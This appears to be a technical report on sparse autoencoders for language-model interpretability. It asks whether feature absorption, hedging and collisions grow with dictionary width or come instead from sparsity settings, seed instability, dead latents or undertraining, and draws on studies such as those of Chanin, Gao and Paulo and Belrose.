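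In a toy model with nested features, a standard SAE absorbed the parent while a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents did not. But the Matryoshka SAE's smallest group of latents is itself a narrow dictionary, and its error would fall further, to 0.029, if the latent hedged. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs have somewhat less absorption but more hedging. Changing how much each group counts in the loss improved the balance but did not remove either problem.

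Jin and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison. They trained several kinds of SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active, using 500 million tokens. The baseline was Batch TopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch rather than the number on each input. OrtSAE adds a penalty for similar decoder directions. The table gives averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The output score measures how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0 matches the result of deleting the activations.

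| Training method | Absorption rate | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka training cut absorption by about 80% but made reconstruction slightly worse. C²R, the method Jin and colleagues propose, cut absorption by about 65% without making reconstruction worse.

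C²R pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. For each latent in the pair, it squares the activations over a batch, adds them up and takes the square root. The penalty is the sum of these two numbers, multiplied by the squared cosine between the directions. In the running example, averaging over inputs instead of adding, the sum is √0.15 + √0.05 = 0.61 for the honest dictionary and √0.10 + √0.10 = 0.63 for the absorbing one. The sum alone therefore favors the honest dictionary, whereas L1 favors the absorbing one. The squared cosine strengthens this preference because it is 0 for the honest pair and 0.5 for the absorbing pair.

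Jin and colleagues describe this as penalizing similar latents for firing together, but the formula gives the same penalty whether they fire on the same inputs or different ones. Much of the benefit may come from pushing similar directions apart. OrtSAE does only that, and it achieved nearly 90% of C²R's reduction, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Varying the penalty's strength gives further evidence of cause and effect. As its coefficient rose from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell at every step, from 0.193 to 0.043. The output score held steady up to a coefficient of 5, then dropped from 0.963 to 0.952. C²R also reduced absorption in Llama-3-8B, from 0.147 to 0.041, and in Qwen3-8B, from 0.007 to 0.002. Qwen's baseline rate was so low that absorption or the first-letter test's ability to detect it must vary greatly between models.

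The absorption rate can fall without the parent's latent firing again, because the original detection rule also stops counting a missed word if the child's latent no longer contains enough of the parent's direction. A direct check would be to count the words each letter's main latent detects before and after the change in training.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) imposes nesting more directly by letting a child latent fire only if its assigned parent fires. An ordinary optimal dictionary would not contain this kind of nested pair. On one layer of GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption than a TopK SAE and about as much as a Matryoshka SAE. It reconstructed better than both. But Tree SAEs had more dead latents.

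Forced nesting does not guarantee that the features are related. One parent latent for expressions of time had a child that fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent also fired weakly on those words. Cao and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 6,000 and 49,000 latents, but they raised L0 from 8 to 64 as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

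In these experiments, changing the objective at a fixed width reduced the absorption rate several-fold, so the objective is a cause of absorption. Width could also matter. In the simplest account, the objective rewards absorption, and a wider dictionary has more child features that can absorb their parents. If so, absorption should rise much more slowly with width under the new methods. As indirect evidence, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes results in which Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on tests of concept detection and removal as they grew, though these tests do not measure absorption itself.

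In C²R and Tree SAE, preventing absorption at a fixed L0 did not make reconstruction noticeably worse. This is hard to explain if absorption frees many latents for other uses. Either it frees few latents in real models, or ordinary training stops far enough from the optimum that another method can improve both absorption and reconstruction.

### Another level of description

Some of what this section calls errors could be legitimate descriptions at a finer level of detail. Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", which for some purposes is more useful than a single latent. On Dorrell's account, "starts with S, except for words with their own latent" is a category of the same kind. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a model may itself merge correlated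 features, in which case a merged latent describes the model correctly even if it does not match a researcher's list.

But a finer description doesn't necessarily reflect finer structure in the model. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalty strengths, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary. Splitting can therefore lower the loss even when there are no subtypes.

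In the absorption case of "short", the probe detects the same "starts with S" direction as in other words, and removing that direction from latent 1085 removed the latent's effect on the answer. The model therefore still used the general direction for this word, and the exception is in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues traced only this case in such detail, and how many absorptions are errors depends partly on whether it is typical. Even a valid partition would mislead someone who saw only the label "starts with S", because the label doesn't identify the missing words.

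## Could sparsity and reconstruction settings explain the collisions?

An SAE's width, L0 and reconstruction error depend on one another, so changing the width also changes at least one of the others. This complicates most comparisons of width, because collisions may depend on sparsity and reconstruction as well as width. In Gemma Scope, for example, absorption was more common in sparser SAEs as well as in wider ones.

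### What else changes with width

Gao and colleagues measured how the three quantities vary together in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4. For an SAE with n latents, k of them active on each input, they fitted the formula

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The error is a fraction of what remains if one always predicts the average activation vector. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents can fire. The second term doesn't depend on width. The formula applies only when k is far below the number of dimensions in the model, since reconstruction otherwise becomes trivial. It gives these errors:

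| Active latents | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

A comparison at fixed L0, along one row, shows what happens when the dictionary grows but the number of active latents stays the same. The result includes any effect of the lower reconstruction error.

A comparison at matched error changes both width and L0. By the formula, a dictionary of 131,072 latents needs only about 28 active latents to match the error of one with 16,384 latents and 128 active. A difference in collisions between the two could therefore come from the more than fourfold difference in L0. None of the collision studies described so far matched different widths on error.

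L0 and reconstruction error can both change with dictionary size when the sparsity penalty is fixed. In the GPT-2 series that Leask and colleagues trained with one L1 penalty, the smallest dictionary had a lower L0 than most of the others. Comparing dictionaries trained this way shows the overall effect of widening a dictionary with the other settings unchanged, but not whether size, L0 or error is responsible for a difference in collisions.

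The best way to separate the effects of width and L0 is to train a grid of SAEs that varies each independently. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does a small version of this with Gemma Scope 2, comparing low and high L0 at 16,000 latents, and then comparing SAEs with 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Its main result, a ranking of how much script, wording, language and meaning matter, held in both comparisons, but the paper did not count collisions.

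### Lower error without better features

Gao and colleagues warned that comparing errors across dictionary widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary has more ways to describe each input. In the limiting case, their infinitely wide SAE reconstructs every input perfectly but reveals no structure. The predictable fall in error with width in the 2024 scaling laws may therefore overstate the progress made by large dictionaries.

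A small example shows the same effect at finite widths. Suppose activation vectors point in every direction of a plane equally often, so there are no distinct features to find. If eight latents have evenly spaced directions and only the closest one fires on each input, the average error is 5.0% of the squared length. With sixteen latents it is 1.3%. L0 is 1 in both cases, so the error falls by almost three quarters at the same sparsity, even though the larger dictionary has found no distinct features.

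The fitted formula seems to contradict the limiting case, because its second term leaves an error of about 0.20 at k = 32 however wide the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activation vector may be unstructured noise, and that extra latents reduce the error from this noise so slowly that it looks constant over any range of widths they could train.

### Gemma Scope's series of widths

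Gemma Scope includes a series of SAEs made for studying the effect of width. Their widths double from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁹ latents (about 16,000 to 524,000), and Lieberum and colleagues used the same set of sparsity penalties at each width. The million-latent SAEs are not part of this series because their penalties covered a different range.

At a fixed penalty, a wider dictionary may contain more latents worth activating, which raises L0, or more specific latents that each replace several general ones, which lowers it. For one penalty setting on Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues report an L0 of about 50 for the whole series, so comparing those SAEs is close to a comparison at fixed L0. The narrowest SAE was trained on half as much text as the others, so the five widths from 2¹⁵ upwards are the safest to compare.

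Even at a constant L0, the average latent fires less often as the dictionary gets wider, because the share of tokens it fires on equals L0 divided by the width. With an L0 of 50, that share is 0.31% at 2¹⁴ latents and 0.0095% at 2¹⁹. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents fired less often in wider dictionaries, although a cluster of very frequent ones remained. The result of any collision test with a minimum firing rate, such as Ait Hou and Hwa's 30% rule, can therefore change with width even at the same L0.

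### How a low L0 causes mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some L0 values are wrong because they make the SAE learn the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving sparser but somewhat less accurate descriptions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest experiment has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two are present, which they call the true L0. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. The SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. They gained a negative component when the correlation was negative, and the features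 did not mix when there was no correlation.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose two perpendicular features of value 1 each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on 5%, and an SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses a feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.050. If the first latent turns 22.5 degrees towards the second feature, the error falls to 0.029. The numbers are the same as for the single hedging latent in the parent-and-child example, even though this SAE has a latent for each feature.

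Adding a third latent makes width look like the cause of the collisions. If the third latent points halfway between the two features, it can reconstruct the inputs where both are present, and the other two latents can return to the correct directions, which reduces the error to zero. But the third latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both features, so the number of shared latents at the 0.7 threshold rises from zero to one. If two latents could fire at once, the original two would reconstruct everything and the third would be unnecessary. In this example, the larger dictionary has more collisions because L0 is too low for the data.

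In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent mixed features. The mixed dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 of 5 (4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction would mean discarding the correct one. Matched-error comparisons are also less neutral than they appear, because a correct dictionary needs more active latents than a mixed one to reach the same error.

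Raising L0 late in training did not fully correct the latents. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

### Finding the right L0

In a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. Their measure is the average absolute pairwise cosine:

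c = [2 / (h(h − 1))] × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|,

where h is the number of latents, dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the sum covers each pair once. For the three directions in the miniature SAE at the start of this report, the cosines are −0.6, −0.6 and −0.28, so c is 0.49.

Mixing raises c because latents that contain parts of the same feature point in more similar directions. If two latents for perpendicular features each have a cosine of 0.3 with a third feature, their cosine with each other rises from 0 to 0.09. In the 50-feature model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near an L0 of 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap.

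They also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. An SAE this narrow should learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present on average, and c was lowest at an L0 near 7.6. The right L0 therefore depends on width, and a comparison at equal L0 can favor either width, depending on which L0 the researcher picks. An L0 of 7.6 suits the 25-latent SAE but is about 30% too low for one with 50 latents, while an L0 of 11 suits the wider SAE but is about 45% too high for the narrower one.

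A fixed penalty might avoid this problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the toy data, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties. If L0 also moved to the right value at each width, a fixed penalty would give a fairer comparison than a fixed L0. But they did not test this across widths, and their penalty differs from the one used in Gemma Scope.

### Whether common SAEs are too sparse

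Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Batch TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using many values of L0. In both models, c jumped once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also scored best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks, which test whether a few latents can detect a known concept. A cursory search of Neuronpedia showed that L0 values below 100 are very common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

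The evidence that very low L0 values cause mixing is stronger than the evidence that 200 is the right value. For the Gemma layer, c stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above the jump, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong. On another Gemma layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. All these SAEs had the same width, so the results don't show whether an SAE with 16,000 or a million latents should also have an L0 near 200.

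Other tests also favor more active latents for some purposes. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested 40, 80, 160 and 320 active latents in SAEs with 16,000 latents, and 320 gave the best probing results in every setting. On SAEBench, a broader benchmark, 320 was not always the best. SAEBench's recommended range is 50 to 150, a compromise because lower values make latents easier to explain, while higher values reduce absorption and some kinds of interference between concepts.

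Correcting L0 would not remove every collision, because training would still reward absorption when features are nested. The toy data did not include nested features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger test with planted features, the best SAE reached an F1 score of only about 0.88 at any L0, while probes trained on the correct answers reached 0.97.

### Feature counts that level off

Sparsity can also determine whether a dictionary keeps dividing features as it grows. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare this division to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or 0.5 to 16 times the number of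 neurons, at L1 strengths from 0.01 to 10.

They counted "effective features" by the formula

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over all inputs. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F is only 1.2. Replacing one of four equal latents with two that each take half its share raises F to 4.8, so splitting and duplication both increase the count.

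At L1 strengths (λ) of 0.1 and above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features. Part of the reason is that a latent is worth activating under an L1 penalty only if it has more than λ/2 left to reconstruct. This threshold is 0.005 at λ = 0.01 and 5 at λ = 10.

A researcher who swept width with the penalty fixed at 0.01 would conclude that larger dictionaries keep dividing features, while one who fixed it at 0.1 would conclude that they stop. But F would also level off if each of the busiest latents served several features, so the plateau isn't evidence that collisions stopped. The task uses only on-or-off bits, so it doesn't test the curved features that could absorb thousands of latents.

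### Benchmarks at several widths

Two benchmarks compare SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and their results appear to conflict on whether width helps. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) found that wider SAEs scored as more interpretable. It used 15 JumpReLU SAEs and pairs of stories that describe the same subject in opposite ways, such as a powerful computer and a useless one.

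The score is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories, plus the largest departure of any latent from its usual activation, minus 0.25 times a measure of how many latents are active.

All three parts of the score can favor a wide dictionary even if collisions don't decrease. The largest of 65,536 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 4.3 on average, compared with 3.6 for 4,096 draws, so taking a maximum favors SAEs with more latents. The widest SAEs also had the fewest active latents, which reduced their deduction. A single responsive latent can produce a high score even if many others respond to several concepts. The score doesn't measure polysemanticity, though Gulko and colleagues read the trend as support for the idea that resolving polysemanticity takes a large dictionary.

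Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in the other benchmark, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, using the same amount of text at every width. For each design and width, they averaged the results of SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. This is closer to a comparison at fixed L0 than most others, although the average L0 within that range could still differ between widths.

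| Measure | What it tests | Change as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts where a latent fires | Improves |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss words that other latents take over | Worsens, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
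| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes one concept | Worsens for most designs, generally improves for Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can detect a known concept | Little clear difference |

Loss recovered and automated interpretability scores improve for every design, but they provide little evidence about collisions. Loss recovered follows reconstruction error, and high scores are easy to get. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on a similar measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Automated interpretability scores do not detect shared labels.

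The spurious correlation removal test is more relevant. Karvonen and colleagues start with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting a person's profession. They switch off the latents most related to gender, usually 20 of them, and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession improves. Most designs scored worse as width increased, even when the number of latents switched off was varied. This suggests that wider dictionaries spread concepts over more latents, and that the decline isn't only due to 20 latents being a smaller share of a wider dictionary. As with the similar test by Leask and colleagues, the scores can't distinguish copies from subtypes or absorption.

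The absorption results provide evidence that the earlier Gemma Scope comparison lacked. Absorption rose with width in every design within the same broad range of L0, so a large change in sparsity is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise was small for Matryoshka SAEs, as one would expect if the training objective causes absorption and greater width creates more opportunities for it.

### Which collision findings survive

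The table sorts the main findings by how well their authors separated width from sparsity.

| Finding | What the comparison controlled | Could sparsity explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rises with width | L0 between 40 and 200 | Not through a large change in L0 |
| Removing a concept gets harder with width | L0 between 40 and 200 | Not through a large change in L0 |
| Hedging falls with width | Width and L0, varied separately | Probably not, since L0 had a much smaller effect |
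| Near-copies are rare in TopK SAEs | L0 varied at one width | No, but the effect of width is untested |
| Sense-blind latents are about as common at 32k and 128k | Similar numbers of active latents; k unknown | Untested |
| Concepts overlap less in a larger Gemma Scope SAE | Neither; L0 was 116 and 93 | Possibly |
| The strongest latent separates word senses better with width | L1 penalty | Untested |
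| Eight unrelated concepts match one GPT-2 latent | One SAE, with an L0 of about 65 | Untested |

The evidence for duplicate and divided features is therefore better controlled than that for shared latents. Over a common range of L0, absorption worsens and concepts become harder to remove as width increases. No comparable test exists for shared latents in language models, and the direction of any bias is unclear. If the GPT-2 dictionaries were too sparse, the larger one may have been further from its best L0 than the smaller. This could have hidden an improvement with width in Ait Hou and Hwa's flat collision ratio. Shared labels are a partial exception, because the argument that they increase with width does not depend on L0.

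No study has yet compared dictionaries of different widths, each at its own best L0, and doing so could change the absorption result too. Higher L0 reduces absorption, and the toy experiments suggest that wider dictionaries need a higher L0. Part of the increase in absorption with width at L0 values of 40 to 200 could therefore come from running the wide dictionaries with too few active latents.

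## Could unstable or incomplete training explain the collisions?

Training an SAE a second time could change its collision count. Training starts from random weights and stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not every latent has converged. The table lists four training problems that can be mistaken for effects of dictionary size.

| Problem | How it can look like a collision | Signature | Control |
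|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The starting weights decide which of several similarly good dictionaries training reaches, and some contain more collisions | The count varies between runs that differ only in seed | Train several SAEs at each width and compare their spread with the effect of width |
| Too few steps | Latents still point between features that they would later separate | The count falls as training continues, even on repeated text | Train until the count stops changing |
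| Dead latents | Features have to share the latents that still fire | Many latents never fire | Compare dictionaries by their number of live latents |
| Too few examples of rare features | A latent meets its feature too seldom to learn the right direction | Errors concentrate in rarely firing latents, and only new text helps | Compare latents with similar numbers of firings |

### SAEs that differ only in their seed

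Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose matched the SAEs' latents one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Greedy matching gave almost the same result.

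Those two percentages come from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of width. But Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia. The proportion of shared latents fell when they added latents or raised k, and rose with longer training. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. The wider SAEs in that series also had less training text per latent, so part of the decline could come from incomplete training.

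A latent without a counterpart can still be easy to interpret. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

### Different rare features or different mixtures

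The seeds may disagree because each run learns a different subset of the model's rare features, in which case every latent could be correct. Alternatively, each run may divide the same features differently, in which case many latents could be arbitrary mixtures.

The first explanation can account for the numbers. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every run learns the same core of common features and fills its remaining latents at random from a pool of rarer ones, the core would have to contain about 38% of the latents to leave 58% unmatched with two runs and 35% with nine. The other 20,000 or so latents would come from a pool of roughly 300,000 rare features, each with a 7% chance of appearing in a given run.

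In this model, the share of unmatched latents would approach zero with enough runs. The curve that best fit Paulo and Belrose's data levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents appear in only one run, though nine runs are too few to be sure.

The trends with width and training time also fit both explanations. A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, where many candidates are about equally useful, and it also has more ways to divide a feature. Longer training gives both runs more time to find the same rare feature and to converge on the same division of a common one.

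In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence to separate the two. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, again with the same data order. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% did. About half of the latents were stable, and 8–10% were unstable.

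The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own subspace did. The unstable latents therefore lay in roughly the same region of the activation space in each run but pointed in different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with planted features in 32 dimensions, where eighty features could point in any direction and twenty lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the twenty had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

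This favors the second explanation for the unstable latents but doesn't rule out the first. By their measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 still spanned the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions, so they could include many rare features that some runs miss.

Collisions among unstable latents would matter less than collisions among stable ones. Unstable latents fired less than half as often and mostly responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to offset the difference in firing rates, but losing the unstable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

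The same study also compared SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents at three layers in each of three models. Between the smallest and largest widths, the unstable share fell at four of the nine layers and rose at five. It fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at an early GPT-2 layer, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at a middle layer of Pythia-160M. The stable share fell at seven of the nine layers. Agreement between seeds therefore tends to decline with width, but not always.

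More training helps up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared data order probably makes seeds easier to match, so runs with different orders might agree even less.

### A score for agreement between runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic about seeds. They measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n latents, with decoder directions aᵢ and bⱼ, it is

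PW-MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where the sum covers the pairs in a one-to-one pairing and the maximum is over all such pairings. Two identical dictionaries score 1, whatever the order of their latents.

TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. This is an average cosine similarity, so it can't be compared directly with the 42% figure. If three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.30, the average would be 0.80, even though a quarter of the latents would have no real counterpart.

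Agreement depended heavily on the SAE's design. On one layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens, TopK scored 0.82, JumpReLU 0.49 and an SAE with an L1 penalty 0.47. Song and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave each design its highest score. Agreement also rose during training for all seven designs they tried, and one was still improving when training ended. Low agreement is therefore partly due to how people train SAEs.

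But studies disagree about which designs are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose L1 SAEs had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed activations less accurately. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs were dead or fired very rarely, which lowers the average score. JumpReLU's score also rose to 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, so an SAE's design alone is a poor predictor of its stability.

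Song and colleagues also report a score of 0.97 for synthetic data, but this measures how well the latents match the planted features. Agreement between runs rose to a similar level. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with up to three active at once, and the SAE had the same number of latents as features and the correct k. In theory, two TopK dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their latents, if they reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly and their encoders recover every sparse combination. This guarantee does not cover SAEs trained on language models because they leave substantial reconstruction errors.

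The scores on language models do not show how agreement changes with width, because the model and k, the number of active latents, also changed. TopK scored 0.82 on Pythia with 16,384 latents and k = 20, and 0.79 on Gemma with 65,536 latents and k = 80.

Song and colleagues' synthetic data do show one way that greater width can lower agreement harmlessly. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, the recovery score was 0.95, but agreement between runs (PW-MCC) was only 0.77. The recovery score covers only the 80 best-matching latents, whereas PW-MCC covers all 160. If those 80 agreed at 0.95, an average of 0.59 among the spare latents would give 0.77 overall. Agreement can therefore fall as width grows because the dictionary has more latents than it needs, even if every feature has a good latent.

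### Features that looked superposed because training was too short

Incomplete training can create the appearance of shared space when there is no shortage of space. Bal ran into this with a toy network that was not an SAE. It had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have a dimension to itself. Bal measured how far each feature achieved this with

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i and the sum includes the feature itself. For vectors of length one, Dᵢ is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others and 0.5 if it shares a line with one opposite feature. Bal counted a feature as superposed if Dᵢ was between 0.1 and 0.9.

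After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features looked superposed when each was present on 5% of inputs, and about 82% did when each was present on only 1%. Bal knew this had to be wrong, because nothing forced the features into superposition. After 8,000 steps, none looked superposed in either setting, and the loss was close to zero. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network needed more steps to separate it from the others.

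The rare latents of a wide SAE may also need more training steps. If a narrow and a wide dictionary were trained for the same number of steps, the wide one could contain more mixed latents because more of its latents were unfinished. This error would be harder to notice than in Bal's network, where Bal knew the right answer. Bal solved the problem by giving more steps to the settings with rare features. Researchers could similarly train wider SAEs for longer and check whether the collision count is still falling.

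### How often each latent fires during training

How much training a latent receives depends on how often it fires. If an SAE has n latents and trains on T tokens, each latent fires T × L0 / n times on average. The table uses an L0 of 50 and compares two token budgets.

| Latents | Average firings with 1 billion tokens | Tokens if the budget grows as n^0.65 | Average firings with that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
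| 16,384 | 3.1 million | 1 billion | 3.1 million |
| 131,072 | 381,000 | 3.9 billion | 1.5 million |
| 1,048,576 | 48,000 | 15 billion | 710,000 |

The exponent of 0.65 comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured how many tokens SAEs on GPT-4 needed before their reconstruction error stopped improving. For GPT-2 it was about 0.6. Both exponents are below 1, so even when dictionaries are trained to that point, larger ones have fewer firings per latent. Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern must break at some point, because the training signal for each latent would otherwise approach zero. A plateau in total error is also weak evidence about the rarest latents, because they contribute very little to it.

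Keeping the average number of firings per latent constant from the first row to the last would take 64 billion tokens. Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs were trained on 16 billion, which gives about 760,000 firings per latent at an L0 of 50. The narrowest SAEs in that collection would average about 12 million.

Averages also hide how few examples the rarest latents train on. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about 100 examples in a billion tokens, whatever the dictionary's width. A narrow dictionary will probably have no latent for it, while a wide one may have a latent that must learn a direction in hundreds or thousands of dimensions from those few examples.

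Song and colleagues grouped the latents of their TopK SAE on Pythia by how often they fired. Multiplying those rates by the 500 million training tokens gives a rough estimate of how many times the latents fired during training.

| Approximate firings during training | Number of latents | Average cosine with the match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 1,200 to 27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
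| 27,000 to 600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 600,000 to 13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 13 million to 296 million | 33 | 0.96 |

If this SAE had a million latents and the same k and training text, the average latent would fire about 9,500 times, which falls in the second row. Greater width could then appear to lower agreement when the only cause was too little training. But firing frequency does not fully explain which latents are shared. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequent latents were the least likely to be shared, yet a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the ones that appeared in every run.

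### Dead latents reduce the real width

A dead latent in a TopK SAE never ranks among the k largest, so it gets no training signal from the reconstruction error. Its decoder direction stays close to its random starting point and has no match in other runs. Only the live latents are left to cover all the features. If 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072 are dead, about 39,000 are live, which is fewer than in a dictionary of 65,536 with no dead latents. A comparison by nominal width would treat the dictionary with fewer live latents as the larger one.

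The share of dead latents depends on much more than width. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports almost none in SAEs trained on GPT-2, but 72% in identical SAEs trained on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to outlier dimensions in the activations, which can leave latents dead before training begins.

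Sparsity also affects how many latents are dead. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, 29% of 9,216 latents were dead at k = 64 and 4% at k = 256. Adding Gao and colleagues' extra loss term for dead latents cut the number at k = 64 from about 2,713 to 38. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when there were many to revive, as in wide dictionaries. Comparing dictionaries at a low L0 and a fixed number of training steps can therefore put a wide one at a disadvantage.

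Dead latents account for only part of the instability. Lim and colleagues found that 69% of the latents in their SAE with k = 256 were dead, and only 3.4% of all its latents reappeared in both other runs. Among live latents, the figure was about 16%, still far below the 64% at k = 64. With 256 latents active, many different sets of directions could probably reconstruct the 512-dimensional activations well, so separate runs could learn different ones.

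Another problem is that "dead" latents can include some that just activate rarely. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. If a latent's feature occurs at random, once in 10 million tokens on average, the latent has a 37% chance of not activating in that window. Gerasimov and colleagues used a much shorter window of 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. Once a rare latent is counted as dead, the extra loss term applies to it and could pull it away from a correct direction.

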